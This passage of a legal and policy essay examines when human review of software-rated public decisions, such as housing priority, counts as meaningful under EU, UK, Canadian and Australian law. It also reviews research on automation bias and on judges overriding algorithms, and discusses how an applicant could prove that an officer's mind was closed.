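The existing Article 22 remains in force but may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewritten article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the states agreed their position in October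 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

### The British test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it provides the Article 22C safeguards that Huq lists, such as human intervention and a right to contest the result.

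The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. If the housing form asks about medical conditions, the council may let software decide alone only in narrow circumstances, for example where the law authorises it and a condition of substantial public interest applies.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) contains similar provisions for the police and other law enforcement bodies, which use the same test but cover only decisions with adverse effects.

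Article 22D lets a minister make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. A minister could therefore declare that a quick check was enough, and the safeguards would no longer apply to decisions checked that way. The declaration would not affect the common-law duty to keep an open mind.

British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but need not follow it, because the EU's Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU. The wording of Article 22A also directs them mainly to what the human did and only partly to how much the score mattered.

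The fullest guidance is the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making). It treats a decision to grant or refuse housing support as significant. A person must be involved in every case before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. Spot checks are insufficient because they leave some cases with no human involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record what the person did.

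The draft compares two cases. In the first, a bank's algorithm sets customers' credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer objects, so the bank's decisions are solely automated. In the second, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, so the decision is a human one.

The second case is easier to review than most because the manager can read a list of late arrivals and ask the worker about them. A housing officer who sees only "23 out of 100" has much less to review. The draft acknowledges that reviewers may find profiling hard to explain or challenge, but does not say how hard it must be before their involvement is no longer meaningful.

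The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026. On 13 November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

For now, organisations largely classify their own decisions, and they often seem to get it wrong. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many who used automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026 also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A council that makes the same mistake will not tell the housing applicant about the safeguards, because it believes they do not apply.

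### The fraud flags case

A recent tribunal ruling shows how little human involvement may be enough for a public body to treat a decision as human. In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt asked the Department for Work and Pensions for the data protection impact assessments covering AI and profiling in its fraud and risk service. Organisations use these assessments to identify the risks of handling personal data. One described the model that assesses fraud risk in advance payments of Universal Credit. The department eventually released redacted copies, and Hurfurt appealed to see more.

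In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal. The panel found that profiling might flag a risk, that a member of staff then checked it, and that software alone took no decisions. It recognised a public interest in understanding how departments use AI in automated decisions, but thought disclosure would not add much to that understanding because staff examined the flagged cases and most of the redacted material concerned other matters. It also called the department's privacy notice inadequate in certain ways.

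The tribunal was deciding a freedom of information appeal on the facts as of May 2022, before Article 22A existed, so it did not have to ask whether the checks were meaningful. Its published reasons do not record how long a check took, what the staff saw besides the flag, or how often they cleared a claim. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), a set of slides for public lawyers, nevertheless lists "not a fully-automated decision" among the main points of the case. If courts applied Article 22A in the same way, a department could avoid the safeguards by showing that somebody looked at each flag, whereas the ICO's draft would require much more.

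### Losing the safeguards

Software can still determine some outcomes when human involvement passes a demanding test of whether it is meaningful. Suppose a council's software rates 1,000 housing applications. Trained officers with the authority to change any rating read every file and follow the rating in 970 cases. They would have reached the same answer without the software in 800 of these cases but not in the other 170, so the software determined the outcome for those 170 people.

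If the officers' involvement is meaningful, none of the 1,000 applicants has the Article 22C safeguards that all of them would have if the council let the software decide alone.

The officers' involvement justifies removing the applicants' right to human intervention, but not their other safeguards. The 30 applicants whose ratings the officers changed are probably better off than they would have been with a right to complain afterwards. But the 170 applicants still have reason to want to know that software rated them and to contest the rating, since they may be the only people who can point out that the software left something out.

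They may have other rights. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that wider data protection law and other rules often require human review and transparency even when Article 22 does not apply. For instance, an applicant can ask for her personal data, which should include her rating, but she won't think to ask for the rating unless she suspects it exists.

### Oversight as a design requirement

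The EU's AI Act partly avoids this gap, because its duties can apply whether or not a person takes the final decision. Article 14 requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and the Act's recitals mention housing assistance. A listed system may be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it only does preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. Software that rated housing applicants would therefore probably be covered in an EU country, even if an officer decided every case.

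Article 14 also explicitly requires that a system's design enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

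These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as housing software (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

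### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, covers technology that either assists or replaces officials. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it, and its duties increase across four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made.

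The 170 applicants in the example would keep their right to an explanation under rules like these. The Canadian approach takes more work because departments have to assess many tools that do little harm, but grading the duties by impact limits the burden. The directive binds only federal bodies, and because it is government policy and not a statute, someone with a complaint may have no direct way to enforce it. Requiring a person to make the final decision also does not ensure that she considers the file before signing.

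Australia has no general statute on meaningful human involvement in automated decisions. Its Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and in 2023 a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. In July 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported that the government was considering such a framework, among other measures, for AI safety. The Attorney-General is to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

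In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with exceptions, and require them to explain automated decisions.

A narrower Australian reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Federal agencies and larger businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes using personal information. They will also have to disclose software that does something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, which covers many automated recommendations. The reform requires only general disclosure and places no duty on the official who uses the recommendation.

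### What the reviewer must be able to do

The table compares what these rules require of a reviewer with the common-law duty.

| Source of the duty | Understand | Disagree | Change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, with the 2017 guidelines | Be competent to review the decision | Consider all the relevant data | Have authority to change it |
| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft | Have training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Review each case, including the data and factors behind the decision | Have discretion and authority to alter it before it takes effect |
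| Article 14 of the AI Act | Be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output | Be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Be able to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Canadian directive, two higher levels | Have training in the system's design and function | Take part at defined points in the process | Make the final decision |
| Common-law duties | Know enough to decide rationally | Be disposed to change her view for a good reason | Treat the recommendation as open to change |

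### Is this less than an open mind, or more?

Nearly everything the legislation and guidance require of a reviewer concerns what she is able to do. An officer could complete her training, have authority to alter any rating and read every file, yet resolve never to depart from a rating because her manager questions every change. She would satisfy Article 14 in full and, on paper, most of the ICO's criteria. She would still have a closed mind, so in this respect the legislation demands less than the common law, which does not allow this.

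The ICO's draft may go further than the common law, since it requires a review that ensures "actual impact on the outcome". It is more sensible to read this as requiring a review that can affect the outcome, because the reviewer would change it if she found a good reason, than to read it literally. The draft would then require roughly the same disposition as the common law. A literal reading would imply that a reviewer who agreed with the software had not been meaningfully involved, which would be as absurd as treating every unchanged decision as proof of a closed mind. A court need not follow the ICO's guidance, and the final version may be worded differently.

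The legislation requires more in other respects. Suppose an untrained officer on her first day reads the letter about the violent former partner. She weighs it fairly, keeps the low rating because others are in greater danger, and records nothing about how she used the software. She has kept an open mind, and a court might well uphold her decision if she knew enough about the rating to use it rationally. Under the ICO's draft, however, her involvement might not count as meaningful because she had no training, and the council would struggle to prove otherwise without a record. If her involvement was not meaningful, the council would owe the applicant the Article 22C safeguards, and the decision itself might be unlawful if the form had asked about the applicant's health.

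Courts do not ordinarily require authorities to design software well, train staff or keep logs in advance. They consider failures to do these things when somebody challenges a decision, and an applicant who does not know about the rating is unlikely to challenge the decision. Regulators can enforce the statutory duties without waiting for a challenge, and the work the AI Act requires has to begin before an authority uses the system.

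The statutory requirements can remove some causes of a closed mind, such as ignorance of the system or lack of authority, although whether such oversight works in practice is a separate question. A court should therefore treat training and authority as evidence that an officer could have disagreed with the rating, and then ask whether she was willing to. Parliament wrote Article 22A to settle when certain data protection safeguards apply, and nothing in its wording suggests that an official who passes the test may stop listening to the applicant.

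## How people respond to automated recommendations

An officer with the training, time and authority to change any rating may still never change one. Researchers have used experiments and court records to learn how people respond to automated advice they are free to reject. They have studied pilots, doctors and bail judges much more than housing officers, and the results depend heavily on the task.

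### Two kinds of mistake

Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of weighing the information oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software did not prompt her. In a commission error, she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The housing officer makes an omission error if she skims the letter about the violent former partner because nothing on the screen marks the file as urgent. She makes a commission error if she reads the letter properly but keeps the "low priority" rating because she assumes the software is more reliable than her own judgment.

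Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that showed what they needed to know, and some also had a reliable but imperfect automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

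*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two later reviews that covered more than the cockpit. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) focused on tools that advise doctors, and showed that wrong advice can lead users to wrong judgments.

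The two errors raise different legal questions. An officer who skims the letter has probably failed to consider it, whatever her attitude. The case is harder to classify if she reads the letter and still follows a wrong rating, because she may have weighed the letter honestly and trusted the software too much, or she may have been unwilling to let any letter change her decision. Experiments usually measure how often people follow wrong advice and seldom show which explanation is true.

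### Advice that confirms a view

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments on deference to algorithms in public decisions in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in all. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

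The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. They did not find selective adherence in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, which they think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

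These results count against the idea that officials defer to a computer because it is a computer. They do not show that people give advice the right weight, since the participants could have overtrusted the algorithm and the expert equally.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They too were selective, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Officers who respond this way can correct a bad tool's errors, but they will find it hard to learn from a good tool when their own intuition is wrong. Similarly, a housing officer who already suspects that applicants exaggerate in letters will find a low rating persuasive, and the applicant then has to overcome both the suspicion and the rating.

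### The effect of a bare recommendation

A recommendation can change decisions even when it tells the decision-maker almost nothing new. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court. From June 2011, a new policy also recommended that judges not require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. Because the method of calculating risk did not change, Albright could compare the cases that gained a recommendation with high-risk cases that did not, before and after June 2011.

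Lenient decisions became about 50% more common in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Part of that rise may have come from judges using the prediction more often, because the policy also required them to consider it, and Albright estimates that they had previously used it in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation alone in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose, by about 15 percentage points, for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors and whom any judge could see were low-risk.

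Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected if a released defendant committed a crime. Her results are consistent with this but do not show it directly. If she is right, the recommendation may have let some judges do what they already thought correct. In a housing office, the same incentive could work against the applicant. An officer who must justify raising an applicant's priority, but not keeping it low, has a reason to keep it low that is unrelated to the letter. A council could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons in both cases, or by showing officers a prediction without a proposed outcome.

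### Trials with language models

Unlike older tools, language models can give a fluent argument for their advice. This may make the advice more convincing, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes the idea as plausible but not yet directly tested.

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead trained people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using and checking AI, diagnosed six invented patients. They could choose to look at ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning,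 while doctors with error-free suggestions scored 85%.

The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the gap in the affected cases was about 28 points. But every doctor had AI advice available, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

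Officials in Colorado were more independent. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims. The adjudicators wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers on past claims, with a language model's draft in some weeks and without one in others. They usually edited the draft, sending it unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarding it. Reviewers who did not know who had written each version preferred the edited versions to the model's own. The model did not improve the average quality of the adjudicators' questions, and it saved them an average of four seconds.

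Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but the conditions were favourable. The adjudicators were fairly experienced, had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching. The model drafted questions rather than decisions, and nobody had planted errors in its drafts. An adjudicator might rewrite every question on a list and still not notice that the most important one is missing.

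Other trials in real workplaces provide less evidence about deference. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. They estimate that the assistant and the specific training led a typical district to resolve 6.3% more cases a year, while appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is reassuring about quality, but a losing party may not appeal even if the judge copied the assistant's reasoning without checking it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors may have used their own judgment, or the chatbot may have suggested roughly what they would have written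 anyway.

### What makes people defer

People defer more to advice that is hard to check, a pattern *Cognitive reshaping* reports in medicine. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. Both problems affect a housing officer who sees only "23 out of 100" and has four minutes for each file.

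A good record also encourages trust, sometimes too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell sharply:

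| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so these figures don't measure error rates in hospitals.

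High stakes do not reliably make people more careful. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined American bail judges who faced contested elections. Just before polling day, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little. Scrutiny seems to have encouraged the judges to choose the option that was easiest to defend.

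Officials may also depart from the usual answer more readily when resources are less scarce. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied homelessness services in St Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of one kind of accommodation when people moved out of it. Exceptions were also most frequent on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing patterns might explain that. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past decisions, so the caseworkers were not overriding a real tool. Still, a housing applicant's letter could have a better chance in a week when three flats fall vacant, even if the officer reads letters just as attentively in other weeks.

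### Which remedies work

Having the officer reach a provisional view before she sees the rating is the remedy that best suits the housing office. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews studies that found this reduces over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it alongside other ways of making people think first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants most disliked the designs that helped them most. Managers may therefore meet resistance from staff.

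Deciding before seeing the rating also stops it from changing the question the officer asks. But the Dutch police results suggest that an officer who has committed herself to a view may accept the rating when it agrees with her and dismiss it when it does not. She should have to reconsider when the rating differs from her view, and the council should not treat her first answer as final.

Explanations of automated recommendations have mixed effects. They did not affect the Dutch officers' trust, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they increased over-reliance. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. "Rated low because the form records no domestic abuse" would help the housing officer because she can compare it with the letter in seconds, but a chart of 40 weighted factors probably would not help her.

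In at least one trial, showing doctors how far to trust each piece of advice improved their diagnostic reasoning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, together with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each suggestion, derived from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points. The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The doctors might also have begun deferring to the traffic light. That would be a mistake in the housing office, where three more models that read only the ticked boxes would all give the wrong rating a green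 light.

Training works better when it is specific. The doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course and still followed wrong advice. The Pakistani judges who learned to use their particular assistant used it more for tasks such as improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

Practice with known errors may also help. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they were still at risk of following wrong advice. A council could also add invented applications with wrong ratings to housing officers' ordinary work. There is little evidence that this would keep officers alert, but the council would at least learn how many of these errors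 they catch.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms and argues that governments have relied on a safeguard that mostly does not work. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often respond to it in biased ways. In his view, the policies also do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An authority can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend, promise that a person will check the results, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

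Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

Under British law, applicants lose the statutory safeguards for automated decisions once an officer's involvement counts as meaningful, which illustrates the second step of his argument.

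The studies that planted errors, with doctors and radiologists as participants, support Green's doubts about human oversight. A defender of oversight could point to two other studies. The Dutch participants did not defer to algorithms in particular, and the Colorado adjudicators improved most of the drafts they received. But neither study tested whether people catch serious errors in a tool they use every day.

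Another reply is that catching some errors is better than catching none. If the software wrongly rates 30 urgent applicants as low priority and officers correct ten of those ratings, those ten applicants are better off. Green could answer that the council might never have bought the software without officers to reassure the public, in which case the oversight policy has left the other 20 worse off. Who is right depends largely on what the council would have done without the policy. If it would have used the software anyway, even weak oversight is worth having.

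Green's argument is a good reason to require authorities to test their reviewers as well as their software. But an officer still has a duty to the applicant to keep an open mind, whether or not officers in general are good at finding errors.

### When overrides make decisions worse

People also reject correct advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how often this happens among bail judges in a large city on the American east coast. The judges' only lawful aim was to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. Between 2016 and 2020, they overrode 18% of an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants, including more than half of its recommendations to detain.

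To compare the judges fairly with the algorithm, the economists measured each judge against what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, since a lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. They also estimated what jailed defendants would have done if free, using similar defendants whom other judges had released. This was possible because cases reached the judges more or less at random.

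Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires, and another in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines on a heart condition had no measurable justification.

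If most overrides are mistakes, an open mind might seem to cost accuracy. But an open mind requires readiness to depart from a recommendation, and an officer can be ready without departing often. Suppose software gives 1,000 applicants a high or low rating, and 900 of the ratings are right:

| Officer | Ratings changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
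| Never departs from the rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Departs rarely, for good reasons | 20 | 16 | 4 | 912 |
| Departs often, on hunches | 200 | 60 | 140 | 820 |

The officer who changed 200 ratings was no more open-minded than the one who changed 20, and may have been less so if she made up her mind based on applicants' names or addresses. The most accurate officer followed the software 98% of the time. How much, if anything, a court can infer from such rates is a question of proof.

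The officer's overrides increase the number of right answers only if more than half of them are right. But some mistakes do more harm than others. If leaving a woman in danger at low priority is four times as bad as wrongly moving someone up the list, the officer should raise the priority once she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the need is urgent. She will then make more mistakes in total but do less harm. The bail study removed differences in how people weigh the two kinds of mistake by holding the release rate constant, so its judges were poor at choosing whom to release, not merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

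### New facts and hunches

The more and less accurate judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm about equally often, and in cases that looked similar on the measures it used. They differed in how they used other information. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on bail. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the more accurate judges did. The more accurate judges paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

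This study provides little evidence about openness to what people have to say, because the judges generally decided from a written report, before they had spoken to the defendant or the lawyers. Many of the overrides were therefore based on the report alone. The hearing that followed usually lasted less than five minutes. The study also concerned decisions with a single measurable aim. Angelova and colleagues note that such comparisons are harder where the law permits several aims, as in sentencing. A housing scheme may also have several aims, since it may have to balance danger, health, overcrowding and time on the waiting list.

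University advisers who talked to students at length did better. Schechtman and colleagues studied five advisers at Georgia State University who received an algorithm's warnings about struggling students and met with those students 5,269 times. About two in three of their interventions appeared to draw on information the algorithm lacked, such as money troubles or a change in career plans. The statistical test behind this estimate cannot prove that the advisers' judgment was good, because an intervention could pass it without helping the student. But the advisers' notes support the finding, and students in the programme were more likely to graduate.

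Bail decisions in Houston show a similar pattern. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple formulas could predict most decisions by 21 magistrates. In a sample of the decisions that none of the well-performing formulas explained, every one involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that were missing from the data. Yet the magistrates agreed with one another in similar cases only about 55% of the time, which supports the argument of councils that want software to make officers more consistent.

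An officer should therefore be more willing to depart from a reliable rating because of a specific fact than because of a general impression. The letter about the former partner is a specific fact that the software never processed. It bears directly on the applicant's need, and the officer can explain why it matters. A feeling that the applicant "doesn't seem desperate", or that she seems honest, has none of these advantages, so officers should be as cautious about hunches in an applicant's favour as about hunches against her.

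A council should not turn this into a rule that officers may depart from a recommendation only when they have facts the software lacked. Software can have a fact and still misjudge it, for example by counting a friend's spare room as secure housing. Some experienced officers may also notice things they cannot easily put into words. But most of the bail judges presumably trusted their instincts too, so a council should ask for evidence that an officer's instincts are good before relying on them. For most officers, a vague doubt is a reason to reread the file or phone the applicant, who may supply a fact that settles the matter.

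A council's officers might still misread letters so often that the council would get more decisions right by forbidding every override. It cannot lawfully forbid overrides while the scheme gives officers discretion, but it can train them, ask a second officer to review departures from the ratings, or send files with letters to the people who handle them best. To make ratings final, the council needs a scheme that leaves officers nothing to decide and the legal power to adopt it.

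## Proving that a mind was closed

The housing applicant may suspect that the officer never considered departing from the "low priority" rating, but in court she would have to prove it. But the file could look the same even if the officer had weighed the letter about her violent former partner and found other applicants in greater need.

### Obstacles for the applicant

Courts presume that officials did their work properly until someone shows otherwise. A council therefore does not have to prove in every case that its staff read the papers, but an applicant who says they did not must prove it, usually with only the decision letter as evidence.

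She is also unlikely to be able to question the officer. The American rule comes from *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the last stage of the dispute over livestock agents' fees at Kansas City. The agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he studied the record and which subordinates he consulted. The Supreme Court said that this should never have happened. Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom no losing party may cross-examine about how he reached his judgment. American courts now allow such questions only in exceptional cases, for example after a strong showing of bad faith. Such questioning is also rare in England, because courts there seldom hear witnesses in judicial review.

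Documents are also hard to get. In an ordinary English lawsuit each side must disclose relevant documents, but in judicial review the court orders disclosure only where it needs the documents to decide fairly. The public body does owe the court a duty of candour, so it must explain fully and accurately how it made the decision, including facts that damage its case. The duty helps little if the council has never counted how often its officers depart from ratings. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) proposes adding audits of the algorithm to the duty, so that judges learn about the system and its data. Such an audit would help this applicant only if it also covered how officers respond to the ratings.

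Even if the applicant proves the fault, she may get no remedy. Since 2015, statute has required English courts to refuse one if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the fault, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. The council might argue that if 97% of the software's low ratings are right, an open-minded officer would almost certainly have kept this one. But in the earlier example, low ratings were wrong for 30% of applicants who left the abuse box blank and sent a letter. At that error rate, a court should not find the same outcome highly likely. Judges also have reason to apply the rule cautiously, because the more confidently they predict what an open-minded officer would have decided, the closer they come to making the decision themselves.

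### A missing fact or a pattern

An applicant has less to prove when an official's reasons leave out a relevant fact. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, contrast this kind of claim with one that alleges over-reliance on software. In the first, the applicant can see the omission, and the court can rule on it without asking whether software caused it. Their example of the second is a triage tool whose "high risk" cases all end in refusals. The court would then have to examine whether officials had come to depend on the flags, using data about many decisions. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that the government may not have collected those data in enough detail, and that the applicant may not be able to get them.

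If the officer's two lines of reasons do not mention the violence, the applicant has the simpler claim. If they read "Letter considered, priority unchanged", she probably needs to prove the pattern.

Canadian courts have heard both kinds of claim about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that immigration officers use to view applications and draft reasons. The government says Chinook does not recommend outcomes, so these cases are weaker than a challenge to a score would be. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe the main rulings. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had made the decision. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made it, and held that the use of AI did not determine whether the decision was reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because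 he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything.

Applicants who pointed to gaps in the reasons did better. In *Safarian* (2023), the court set aside a refusal whose reasons were mostly stock phrases and did not make sense on the facts. In *Khosravi* (2023), an officer had not properly considered a student's explanation of her study plan. The judge said a decision might be unreasonable if a tool gave the officer a truncated view of the application, but did not find that Chinook had caused the officer's failure in this case.

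Both kinds of claim appeared in *Mehrara* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business, wanted to study management in Canada. An officer refused her a permit, partly because the course did not seem to fit her career. Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. She relied on the officer's failure to produce the user manuals, the similarity between the officer's sworn statement and one from another case, and her own estimate of how long the officer could have spent on the file. The Federal Court of Canada (2024) called these concerns speculative and refused to drop the presumption that officers who use Chinook consider all the evidence. Mehrara still won, because she had explained in detail why she needed the course and the officer had not said why that explanation failed.

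The department deleted the Chinook material every day, so her lawyers had not applied for an order to produce it. The judge did not need it, but he said that systematic deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the material might matter in other cases. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* connects the ruling to a general Canadian rule that shields officials' deliberations unless there is reason to think they were unlawful. It concludes that campaigners would learn more about such tools through access-to-information requests and changes to the law. The rule is close to circular for a claimant, since the deleted material might have given her a reason to suspect unlawfulness.

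The judge in *Mehrara* also thought that a court could tell whether an officer had considered relevant evidence by checking whether the reasons analysed it. This test works tolerably well when officers write their own reasons, but much less well when software drafts them, because a language model can produce a thoughtful paragraph about a letter that no officer has opened. The draft reasons in *McQueen* were wrong about what the minister had read. If the reasons don't mention the letter, that is still good evidence that the officer ignored it, but a careful discussion of the letter is now weaker evidence that she considered it.

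### Reasons, timings and screens

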